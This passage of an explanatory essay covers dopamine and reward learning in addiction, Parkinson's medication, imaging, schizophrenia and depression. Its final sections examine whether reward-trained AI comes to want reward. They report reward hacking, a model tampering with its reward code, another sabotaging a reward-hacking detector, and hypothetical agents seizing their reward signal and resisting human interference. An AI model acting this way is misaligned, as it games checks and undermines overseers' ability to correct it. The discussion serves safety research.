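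If Redish's theory is right, blocking should fail with drugs. Even when a light already predicts cocaine, the cocaine should still produce a positive error, and an animal should learn about a tone added to the light. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats and found normal blocking. The simplest version of the theory is therefore probably wrong, at least for cocaine under those conditions. A drug could still exaggerate the error even if learned predictions can reduce it.

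The accounts also differ about when craving can change. In Redish's model, a cue's value grows through further drug experience. Under incentive sensitisation, stress or a dose of the drug can immediately strengthen the craving a cue triggers. Zhang and colleagues tested the second account using two cues in a row followed by sugar. Rats that had received repeated amphetamine a month earlier showed increased firing in the ventral pallidum, mostly at the second cue, just before the sugar. A prediction error should have been largest at the first cue, because that cue already predicted the sugar. However, these were not dopamine neurons, and neurons that receive dopamine may not fire in the same pattern as those that release it.

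Human evidence is consistent with the broad claim that wanting can grow without liking. Terry Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users repeatedly chose a dose so low that they could not tell it from a placebo. They chose it without noticeable pleasure, but ordinary reinforcement could also have produced this preference without their awareness.

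Researchers still disagree about whether addiction leaves the dopamine system overactive or underactive. Some brain scans show fewer available D2 receptors or a weaker dopamine response in people with addictions, which some researchers interpret as a loss of reward. Terry Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause the receptor loss, and that the absence of drug cues in the scanner may suppress a sensitised response. The second point is plausible, because cocaine users released more dopamine when they prepared the drug with their usual equipment. But it makes their theory harder to refute, because a weak response in the laboratory no longer counts against it.

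Withdrawal also matters more for some drugs than others. In 2024 Fabrice Chaudun, Christian Lüscher and colleagues separated two effects of the opioid fentanyl in mice. Removing opioid receptors from the VTA eliminated the dopamine response and the drug's positive reinforcement but did not prevent withdrawal. Removing them from part of the amygdala eliminated the unpleasant signs of withdrawal. Opioid users may therefore seek the drug both because its cues attract them and because stopping is painful.

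### Compulsions caused by medication

Some of the clearest human evidence that dopamine can create new desires comes from patients with Parkinson's disease who take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, mainly those of the D2 family. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of such behaviour.

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the DOMINION study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these impulse control disorders, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. In 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues reported on a French cohort they had followed over time. Among patients without such a disorder at the start, 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of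 those who never had. The French figures are higher partly because they include every new case over five years, while the DOMINION figures include only people affected at one point in time.

Neither study assigned the drugs at random, and doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders. But the disorders often fade after patients stop taking the agonist, and people who take agonists for restless legs can develop them too, so Parkinson's disease alone cannot be the cause.

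Incentive sensitisation is one explanation for these compulsions. While patients looked at images related to the compulsion, l-DOPA released more dopamine in the striatum of affected patients than of others. Some patients also take far more l-DOPA than their doctors prescribe, and the extra dopamine it releases in them correlates with how much they say they want the drug, not how much they like it. The opponent model offers another explanation, that an agonist could mask the dopamine dips that drive learning from losses. Incentive sensitisation predicts that an agonist can increase the pull of a cue before the patient has had any new wins or losses, which should not happen if impaired learning from losses is the whole cause.

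## Human evidence, mood and mental illness

Dopamine medication can change what people want, but these effects reveal little about the brief signals central to the prediction-error theory. Most human evidence about these signals comes from functional MRI, with some from electrodes in patients undergoing brain surgery and from drug experiments with volunteers.

### Finding errors in a brain scan

To look for prediction errors in a scan, researchers need an estimate of the error on every trial, which they get by fitting a learning model to people's choices. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, used a typical procedure. People chose between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which paid £1 on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. In the model, each symbol has a value Q that starts at zero. After each choice,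 the value of the chosen symbol changes by

Q ← Q + α(R − Q),

where R is the payment. The probability of choosing symbol A over symbol B is

P(A) = exp(Q_A/β) / [exp(Q_A/β) + exp(Q_B/β)],

where β, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. The researchers found the α and β that made people's actual choices most probable, then used the model to calculate the error on each trial. With a learning rate of 0.3, for example, two wins followed by a miss give errors of +1, +0.7 and −0.51.

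The researchers placed each prediction error at the time of the outcome and adjusted the resulting series for the slow rise and fall of blood oxygen. They then used regression to measure how closely the signal in each brain region followed the errors, and found the clearest matches in the striatum.

The error R − Q contains the reward R, so a region that responded only to money would also correlate with it. One check is to enter R and Q into the regression separately, since an error signal should rise with R and fall with Q. In 2010 Robb Rutledge, Mark Dean, Andrew Caplin and Paul Glimcher used a stricter test, which does not depend on a particular learning rate or measure of value. They scanned people who won or lost $5 in lotteries with different odds. Any signal that encodes a reward prediction error must satisfy three axioms:

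- If winning evokes more activity than losing in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery where both can happen.
- If a win evokes more activity in one lottery than in another, a loss must too.
- Outcomes that people fully expect must all evoke the same activity.

Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms, but activity in the anterior insula did not and seemed closer to a salience signal. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied the same approach to the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, which change much faster than blood oxygen.

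A region can pass this test without dopamine being responsible because, as Schonberg (2010) points out, the MRI signal does not measure dopamine release. Diederen and Fletcher (2020) add in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* that dopamine neurons make up only part of the midbrain regions that scanners can distinguish, and that the exact position of these regions differs between people.

### What the scans have found

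Corlett, Mollick and Kober (2022), in *Meta-analysis of human prediction error for incentives, perception, cognition, and action*, combined 464 comparisons from 263 papers, covering 6,454 people. Prediction errors were associated with activity in the midbrain, striatum, insula and large parts of the cortex. Activity associated with errors about rewards, perceptions and beliefs overlapped in the striatum and insula. This fits the proposal that dopamine signals violated expectations in general, but the analysis treated any two results within about a centimetre of each other as overlapping. Different neurons could produce the same overlap, whether or not dopamine was involved.

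The literature is also biased toward the striatum and midbrain, because many researchers looked for prediction error signals only there, as the animal recordings had led them to expect. Those who searched the whole brain more often reported signals in frontal, parietal and visual cortex. An earlier meta-analysis by Elsa Fouragnan and colleagues (2018) concluded that the brain represents the sign and size of an error separately, so a map of "prediction error" may combine more than one signal.

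Some imaging results resemble findings in animals. In *Anatomical and functional organization of the human substantia nigra and its connections*, Zhang, Larcher and colleagues (2017) found that the inner part of the substantia nigra responded more to winning money than to losing it, while the lower and outer parts responded equally to both. In the monkey recordings with air puffs, value signals were also nearer the midline and salience signals further out. In *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, Nio, Pais Pereira and colleagues (2026) report that the VTA and cerebellum interacted when an expected unpleasant outcome did not occur, which is consistent with a reward-like prediction error.

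### Recordings during surgery

In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from the substantia nigra of ten patients who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for Parkinson's disease. The patients played a game in which they learned which of two decks of cards paid more often. Fifteen presumed dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected gains than after unexpected losses, but their firing differed little between expected gains and expected losses.

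Stimulating the substantia nigra can alter learning, but the effect may not come from dopamine neurons. Ramayya, Pedisich and colleagues (2017) found that the change in learning depended on how close the electrode was to presumed GABA neurons (*Proximity of Substantia Nigra Microstimulation to Putative GABAergic Neurons Predicts Modulation*).

In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, Kishida and colleagues (2016) used voltammetry to measure dopamine release in 17 patients. The patients repeatedly chose how much of their money to invest in a market, then saw the price rise or fall. Dopamine seemed to combine the reward prediction error with a counterfactual error, which reflects how much better or worse the outcome could have been. The researchers had expected it to follow the reward prediction error alone.

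Suppose a person with $100 invests 20% and the market rises by 10%. The person gains $2 but misses another $8. If b is the share invested, r is the market's return and the person expected no change, subtracting the missed gain from the actual gain gives

br − (1 − b)r = (2b − 1)r.

The result is negative for small investments in a rising market and positive for large ones. In a falling market the signs reverse, so a small investment gives a positive result even though it loses money.

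In *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016) compared these measurements with scans of 54 other people who played almost the same game. The table shows their results for small and moderate errors.

| Share invested | Dopamine release | MRI signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | Higher after negative errors | Higher after positive errors |
| 60–80% | No significant difference | Higher after positive errors |
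| 90–100% | Higher after positive errors | No significant difference |

The MRI signal was therefore a poor guide to dopamine in this game. However, the two groups differed in health and age, and Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. The dopamine values are also estimates from a statistical model that the researchers trained on electrode recordings in solutions of known concentration. If the estimates also pick up another substance in the brain, the reversal could partly reflect that substance.

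Later voltammetry studies have not resolved these doubts. In 2018 Rosalyn Moran and colleagues estimated serotonin levels in 14 patients playing the investment game and found that they tended to rise after negative errors, as the opponent theory of dopamine and serotonin predicts. Measurements during a different learning task suggest that human dopamine can signal errors about both rewards and punishments, perhaps through separate pathways.

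### Drugs, learning and choice

Drug experiments can test whether dopamine affects learning in healthy people. Pessiglione and colleagues gave 13 people 100 milligrams of l-DOPA, which raises dopamine, and another 13 people 1 milligram of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Another 13 had taken a placebo earlier. The l-DOPA group won more money than the haloperidol group (£66.70 against £61.00), but did not lose significantly less when the task was to avoid losses.

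The drugs also changed the striatum's response to prediction errors about gains. The researchers set the difference between its responses to positive and negative errors in the placebo group at £1. On that scale, the difference was £1.29 with l-DOPA and £0.71 with haloperidol. When they changed the reward in the model to these amounts and left everything else the same, the model reproduced how well each group chose.

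The choices alone could not have shown that the drugs affected learning, because in the model a drug that enlarges prediction errors produces the same behaviour as one that makes people choose more consistently. Multiplying every reward by 1.29 multiplies every Q by 1.29. Since choice depends on Q/β, where β is the temperature, dividing β by 1.29 has the same effect. If one symbol is worth 0.6 more than the other and β is 0.3, the person chooses the better symbol 88% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 1.29 increases this to 93%, and so does lowering β to 0.23.

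The case for an effect on learning therefore depends on the scans, and later scans have given different results. Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, tried to replicate the original result with 31 men, who each took l-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo on different days. They found little evidence that l-DOPA improved learning compared with haloperidol (p = 0.51) or changed the brain's response to errors. The men chose the better symbol on 87% of trials with the placebo and 84% with either drug.

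The doses were higher than in the original study and the men did only the part of the task with gains, so this was not an exact repetition. But the researchers did find a possible effect on choice. In their model, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. Both drugs seemed to lower the threshold, which makes choices faster and more prone to error. Haloperidol may have acted like l-DOPA because a low dose can mainly block the receptors through which dopamine neurons limit their own dopamine release. If so, the original study may not have simply compared a drug that raises dopamine with one that blocks it.

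Other drug studies are also mixed. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* reports that l-DOPA weakened error signals in the striatum of healthy young men. It also notes that Pessiglione's study used small groups and found a stronger signal with l-DOPA only in comparison with haloperidol, not placebo. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* isolated choice by testing people without feedback after they had finished learning, and found no effect of l-DOPA on their choices. Dopamine drugs probably affect both learning and choice in people, but no single pattern has held up across doses, ages and tasks.

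### Momentary happiness

If people's moods depended only on how much they received, expectations would not matter. In 2014 Rutledge and colleagues tested this with 26 people who chose between certain amounts and gambles in a scanner, rating their happiness every two or three choices. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives their equation:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁Σγᵗ⁻ʲCRⱼ + w₂Σγᵗ⁻ʲEVⱼ + w₃Σγᵗ⁻ʲRPEⱼ.

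CR is a certain reward that the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a chosen gamble, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus that average. Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each kind of event affects mood, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.6, an event five trials ago has 8% of the influence of the latest one.

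For a single gamble with outcome R, the last two terms come to

w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV.

If w₃ is larger than w₂, the same outcome leaves a person less happy when they expected more. Suppose w₂ is 0.5 and w₃ is 1. Winning £10 on a gamble with an average payoff of £2 adds 9 to happiness, but winning £10 on one with an average payoff of £8 adds only 6. Higher expectations still improve mood before the outcome, because EV contributes to happiness as soon as the person accepts the gamble.

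The equation fitted the ratings in the laboratory, and activity in the ventral striatum during the task helped explain changes in happiness. The researchers then put a version of the task in a smartphone app and found the same pattern in 18,420 people. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that people's happiness also depended on what a partner received. On average, unequal outcomes made people less happy, even when they had received more than their partner.

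In these tasks, people could learn nothing from a gamble's outcome that would help with later choices. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which people had to learn each option's chance of winning, while the size of the prize varied independently. If someone thinks the chance is 50% and wins, the error in probability is 0.5, whether the prize is 20 points or 80. Happiness followed this error, which was relevant to learning, but not the error in the number of points, although people did take the size of the prize into account when choosing.

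None of these happiness ratings measures dopamine. Rutledge and colleagues tested dopamine's role more directly in 2015 by giving 30 people l-DOPA, which increased their happiness after some rewards. But this effect does not show that mood normally depends on dopamine bursts. Blain and Rutledge's result also makes it unlikely that people simply feel the standard reward prediction error. If they did, an unexpectedly large prize should have made them happier than a small one. The equation describes how mood depends on recent events, but a brain could calculate this without using dopamine to produce the feeling.

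### Schizophrenia

Schizophrenia involves hallucinations and delusions (positive symptoms), and often apathy and reduced pleasure (negative symptoms). In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that patients' dopamine neurons release dopamine at the wrong times, which makes ordinary events seem important. According to this aberrant salience hypothesis, delusions develop as the person tries to explain why those events seem important.

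Under the simple learning rule, with a learning rate of 0.2, a false burst of 0.5 at a neutral event would give the event a value of 0.1. If nothing followed the event the next ten times it occurred, its value would fall to about 0.01. A lasting delusion therefore requires repeated false bursts, or an explanation that persists without them.

Several findings support a link with dopamine. *The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia* (Millard, Bearden and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that the dopamine fibres in patients' striatum can make more dopamine than normal, and that this is related to their positive symptoms. Patients also learn too readily about irrelevant cues. Blocking is weaker in people with acute schizophrenia, and latent inhibition is weaker in unmedicated patients. Haloperidol strengthens latent inhibition in healthy people. These results agree with the mouse experiments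 in which extra dopamine abolished latent inhibition. However, *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia* notes that a single dose of amphetamine can bring symptoms back in stable patients but does not make healthy people psychotic. Extra dopamine release therefore seems insufficient by itself to cause psychosis.

The hypothesis also has to explain why the same patients learn poorly from rewards, particularly when rewards are uncertain. If their dopamine system were simply overactive, they should learn too much about reward cues as well. Tiago Maia and Michael Frank suggested that spontaneous dopamine bursts increase while responses to relevant events weaken. The first change would produce false associations, and the second would impair learning from real rewards. Millard and colleagues propose instead that different dopamine circuits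 support learning about neutral and rewarding events, and that schizophrenia alters the balance between them. The evidence for such circuits comes mainly from rodents, and researchers have few ways to test them in patients.

Antipsychotic drugs complicate the imaging evidence because they block dopamine receptors. *Abnormal reward prediction-error signalling in antipsychotic naive individuals with first-episode psychosis* studied people who had never taken these drugs and still found abnormal error signals. But *Schizophrenia Patients Show Largely Similar Salience Signaling Compared to Healthy Controls* found few differences in a task where people only watched. According to the second paper, earlier studies had found the clearest abnormalities in unmedicated patients and in tasks that required action, so the two results may be compatible.

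Researchers also disagree about whether scans in delusion research isolate prediction errors. Critics argued that the comparisons also captured memories of earlier cues. In reply, *Delusions and prediction error* defends the original experiment with healthy people but concedes that the studies of patients used a less closely matched comparison.

The theory helps explain the limits of treatment. Drugs that block D2 receptors could make false signals less compelling, but they would not restore a weak response to real rewards. These drugs often reduce positive symptoms but do little for negative symptoms or problems with thinking. Kapur also argued that the drugs do not erase beliefs patients have already formed, so patients need time to work through them. In 2024 American regulators approved xanomeline with trospium, a schizophrenia treatment that acts on acetylcholine receptors instead of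 blocking dopamine receptors.

### Depression

Many people with depression have anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure in things they used to enjoy. One explanation is that they learn less from rewards. In a task that Diego Pizzagalli and colleagues developed, people repeatedly judge which of two very similar pictures they have seen, and correct answers for one picture earn rewards more often. Healthy people come to favour the more often rewarded answer, while people with depression tend to do so less.

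A weaker preference could mean that they learn more slowly or that the reward matters less to them. If ρ is a person's sensitivity to reward, the learning rule becomes

V ← V + α(ρr − V).

The learning rate α determines how fast the value changes, while reward sensitivity ρ determines where it settles. With a ρ of 0.5, a reward of 1 never acquires a value above 0.5. In 2013 Quentin Huys and colleagues reanalysed 392 sessions of Pizzagalli's task and found that depression and anhedonia reduced reward sensitivity more than they affected the learning rate. In healthy people, a low dose of pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, affected the learning rate more than reward sensitivity. If this is right, slow learning is not the main problem in depression, although lower reward sensitivity is hard to distinguish from more random choice, as in the drug experiments.

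Brain scans have not settled whether depression weakens prediction errors. Poornima Kumar and colleagues (2018) found weaker error signals in the striatum of unmedicated patients. But Rutledge and colleagues (2017) found normal signals in the ventral striatum of 32 people with moderate depression, whose happiness also responded normally to prediction errors. Among 1,833 users of the smartphone app, those with more depressive symptoms had a lower baseline mood, w₀. These people may feel worse in general but react just as strongly to a pleasant surprise.

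Another explanation is that depression makes effort seem more costly. In 2012 Michael Treadway and colleagues let people choose between an easy task for a small payment and a harder one, with many rapid button presses, for a larger payment. People with depression chose the harder task less often, much as Salamone's dopamine-depleted rats avoided pressing a lever for better food. But people should choose the harder task only if

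ρ × (extra payment) > extra effort cost,

so they may refuse because the effort seems greater or because the money matters less. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the payment and the effort independently, and also measure how much people value rewards that require no work.

Because dopamine may play a role in depression, researchers have tested dopamine agonists as treatments. In 2025 Michael Browning and colleagues published a trial of about 150 patients whose depression had not responded to several antidepressants. Over 12 weeks, symptom scores fell by 6.4 points on a 27-point scale in patients who added the agonist pramipexole to their medication, compared with 2.4 points in those who added a placebo. About a fifth of the pramipexole group stopped taking it because of side effects, and dopamine agonists can also cause the compulsions seen in Parkinson's patients.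 The improvement could come from better learning, greater sensitivity to reward or more willingness to make an effort. Measuring all three before and early in treatment would show which changes first in the patients who recover.

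## What reward signals do to the motives of learning systems

A dopamine drug could change how much a patient learns from a reward, how much reward the patient expects, or how much the patient wants it. These correspond to three roles of reward, as a teaching signal that changes the learner, a quantity the learner predicts, and a goal the learner pursues. Reward can play one of these roles in a system without playing the others. A young zebra finch uses dopamine signals to learn to sing, for example, but nothing suggests that it sings in order to raise its dopamine.

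Researchers disagree about whether a system trained by reward comes to want reward. The question also matters for AI, because engineers train AI systems with reward signals that only approximate what they intend.

### Where the brain's reward signal comes from

Engineers choose the reward function of an artificial learner. In animals, innate circuits that monitor the body determine much of what counts as reward. Food provides two signals, a quick estimate of its nutrients from the mouth and a slower measurement from the gut.

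The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes a dopamine pathway involved in this learning. James Grove and colleagues in Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, put glucose or a liquid nutritional formula directly into the stomachs of mice, bypassing taste. According to The Brighter Side of News' *UCSF study reveals how digestion helps the brain learn to love coffee*, dopamine in part of the amygdala began to rise about 48 seconds after the formula reached the stomach and stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended.

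The mice were then offered two flavoured drinks. Licking one sent glucose to the stomach, and licking the other sent water. Over six days, the share of licks for the glucose flavour rose from about 35% to 81%. Mice did not develop this preference if the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the VTA during training. Activating the dopamine fibres made mice prefer a flavour that brought no calories. Brain scans of people showed related responses in the left amygdala.

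A delay of 48 seconds is far longer than eligibility traces in the striatum last, so something must preserve or revive the memory of the flavour. Research on nausea suggests one way this could happen. The Transmitter reports that in mice, brainstem neurons that respond to nausea reactivate amygdala cells that encode a recently tasted food, but only if its flavour was new. The brain seems innately disposed to treat new foods as the most likely cause of illness.

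Thirst has its own slow signal. Knight's laboratory had earlier found dopamine neurons that track hydration tens of minutes after a mouse drinks. Mice learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, unless the researchers silenced VTA dopamine neurons after the mice drank. The brain's primary reward therefore combines several measurements, which arrive at different times and reach different regions.

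These signals can also conflict with the body's needs. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that VTA dopamine neurons keep mice eating tasty food whether or not the animals need it. Semaglutide, an obesity drug, at first reduced the mice's appetite for such food. With repeated treatment, the appetite and the neurons' activity both returned, but inhibiting the neurons during eating reduced the appetite again. A pleasant taste usually indicates nutrients, but the circuit rewards the taste even when the animal doesn't need more food.

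### Turner's argument

The mice with artificially activated dopamine fibres came to seek a useless flavour. They had learned to want something that accompanied the teaching signal, which need not mean that they wanted the signal itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a general argument of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His argument has four main steps:

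1. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. During training, those thoughts are mostly about the task.
3. Training therefore produces an agent that pursues the task, or something that usually went with it.
4. If the agent later discovers how to control its reward, it will see that doing so would change its goals, and this gives it a reason not to.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Pressing the button strengthens the robot's habits, such as recognising and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does, but knowing this does not give it a reason to press the button.

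The mathematics of simple policy-gradient methods, the kind of algorithm Turner has in mind, shows why the first step is plausible. After an action a in state s, the learner changes its settings θ by

Δθ = αR∇log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, α is the learning rate and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing that action. The last term, ∇log π(a | s), gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward only scales this change, so the learner does not need to know that reward exists.

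Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button, which would give a reward of 100. This reward has no effect on the robot until it presses the button. But if θ is the log-odds of pressing and α is 0.1, a single accidental press adds 10 to θ and raises the chance of another press to about 2%. Turner acknowledges this danger and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

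He also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting rubbish away. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but few people make fitness their main goal.

This reply is less convincing when training rewards something other than the task. If a careless trainer sometimes rewards the robot for hiding rubbish under a rug, a robot that aims at reward will earn more reward than one that aims at a clean room. The fourth step is also less reassuring than it sounds. Turner quotes a colleague, Quintin Pope, who notes that an AI might seize the button to prevent anyone from changing its goals. The trainer would then lose control even though the AI did not want reward.

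Turner limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods and accepts that agents may acquire a weaker interest in reward. He also suspects that most people would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) start with a different kind of agent, which predicts how much reward each plan will bring and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 indicating how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

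The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera records. The agent can test which is correct by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left and it loses one step's reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is correct, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps, or about 400 in total. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives this hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%.

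Once the test succeeds, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from interfering. The argument requires several assumptions:

- The agent can think of both hypotheses and has no strong bias towards the intended one.
- It understands the value of testing them, and the test is cheap.
- Some available course of action gives it control of its reward.
- It can outwit people who try to stop it.

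Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) that humans would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies, including imitation of people, risk aversion and myopia. A myopic agent considers only the near future. In the example above, an agent with only one step left after the test could gain at most 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would lose by running the test. But a myopic agent would be less useful for long projects.

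This argument and Turner's concern different agents, so they do not directly contradict each other. Turner's agent uses reward only to learn, while Cohen's also uses predicted reward to choose actions. The disagreement is about which agent a capable system trained by reward will resemble.

### Byrnes's account of the brain

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has an account of the brain that lies between these positions. He divides the brain into a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a learning system that includes the cortex and striatum. Innate circuits in the steering system supply rewards. The learning system builds a model of the world and learns how attractive each idea in that model is. A plan appeals to a person if its ideas have acquired a high value.

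On this account, someone may come to want an activity, the feeling it brings or both, depending on which ideas were active when the reward came. Like Cohen's agent, the person plans, but the person judges plans by their learned appeal instead of calculating future reward. The innate circuits keep training these values throughout life, so a few doses of a drug can change what a person wants.

In 2025, Byrnes applied his account to a proposal for AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton had argued that AI agents should learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on real measurements. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback from people would adjust the reward function when it caused problems.

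Byrnes replied that this doesn't solve the central problem. A capable agent could falsify the measurements or pressure the user into giving good feedback, and people can't correct a reward function if the agent prevents them from objecting. He thinks most people care about others because innate circuits reward certain thoughts about other people as well as certain actions. If so, engineers need to learn how those circuits work, and nobody yet understands them in enough detail to copy them.

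Silver and Sutton's proposal is most plausible while people can still notice a bad reward function and change it. Byrnes's objection is about agents capable enough to stop people from doing so. Evidence from the brain supports Byrnes better on hunger and thirst, where researchers have traced the circuits, than on concern for others.

### What animals and people show

Many people know that opioids are intensely rewarding and never try them. This fits Turner's account, in which knowing about a reward does not create a desire for it. But someone who did want to maximise lifetime reward might also refuse opioids, because addiction could reduce their later rewards, so the example alone does not show why people abstain.

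Self-stimulation experiments show how animals behave after they have experienced the signal directly. Olds and Milner's rats returned to the electrode, and Scientific American reports a similar result with the nerve that connects the gut to the brain. Stimulating its branches in mice released dopamine, and the mice repeatedly poked their noses into holes to stimulate it themselves. Both arguments predict this behaviour. A reward planner would seek the stimulation, but so would an animal in which the signal had only reinforced the last action. A more useful test is whether an individual seeks the signal before experiencing it, but researchers have no way to tell a rat what an electrode does.

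The salt experiment comes closer to such a test, because the rats approached the salt lever before it had led to anything good. Strengthening past decisions cannot explain this, so Turner's first step is an incomplete account of motivation in animals. Yet the rats seemed to want the salt, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they wanted a reward signal. In Byrnes's 2020 account of the experiment, a learned prediction of salt reaches innate circuits, which respond according to the body's current need.

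Habits formed through action prediction errors are a problem for any theory that treats all behaviour as goal-directed, because an animal can repeat an action after it has stopped wanting the result.

The biological evidence as a whole fits Byrnes's mixed account better than a pure version of either argument. It gives little reason to expect every reward-trained system to seek its own reward signal, but self-stimulation experiments show that an animal can quickly start to seek that signal once it has access to it.

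### How language models differ from brains

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn first from a huge amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve their answers. The trained models differ from animals in several ways that affect these arguments.

| Feature | Animals | Typical language models | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before reward training | Little or none about reward signals | Much text about rewards and AI | Training can strengthen existing thoughts about reward |
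| Learning during use | Continues throughout life | Developers usually fix the model's settings first | Success after release does not reinforce the model directly |
| The critic | Keeps supplying errors | Developers discard it after training, or never use one | No separate teaching signal operates during use |
| Bodily needs | Change the value of food, water and salt | None | Nothing corresponds to hunger or thirst |

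The first difference weakens Turner's argument, as he has since acknowledged. In 2022 he was thinking of agents that would acquire other goals before they learned what reward was. A language model already knows what reward is when reward training begins, so he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though still not the default.

The fixed settings weaken a direct comparison with addiction. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people learn and act at the same time, whereas an agent whose training has ended only acts. Such an agent can still pursue a goal it acquired earlier, and it can adapt through changes in its activity, as the network in meta-reinforcement learning did. But if the agent took control of its reward signal after release, the behaviour that gave it control would not be strengthened unless training resumed.

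### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

A language model may represent its chance of success even without a separate critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe still worked when it used fewer than 1% of the neurons, the individual numbers that make up this activity. The researchers named this small subset value neurons.

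In one model, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, each tested separately. Removing random neurons reduced it only to 74.6%. In another test on one layer, removing value neurons had little effect on factual recall.

The researchers also looked for prediction errors. At the end of each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If a paragraph raised the chance of success from 40% to 80%, the error was about +0.4. A second probe could estimate these errors from a few "dopamine neurons". Using its estimates to choose the best of four possible next steps throughout an answer gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

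These results don't fully support the name "dopamine neurons." Dopamine changes synapses, but the model's parameters stayed fixed in these tests, so its neurons did not cause any learning. The researchers also trained the probe only on errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. They call their evidence from removing neurons preliminary, partly because value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, and removing those could impair the model in general.

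The predictions were also only modestly accurate. Before an answer began, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and question length alone scored 0.62. In the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both sets of questions. The study shows that models contain information about likely success, but it doesn't show that they want success or reward.

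### Do language models learn to want reward?

Models often exploit mistakes in how developers score their work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argues that such a model aims to pass the tests rather than to get the reward itself. The distinction matters less to a user with broken code, but it affects what the model would do if it could change its reward directly.

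In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it access to code that appeared to calculate its reward. The model altered that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, so the training did not make it seek reward consistently. But a model without this training never altered the code in 100,000 trials, so some of the tendency to cheat had spread to tampering with the reward.

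In 2025, Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but problems remained when it worked on tasks independently.

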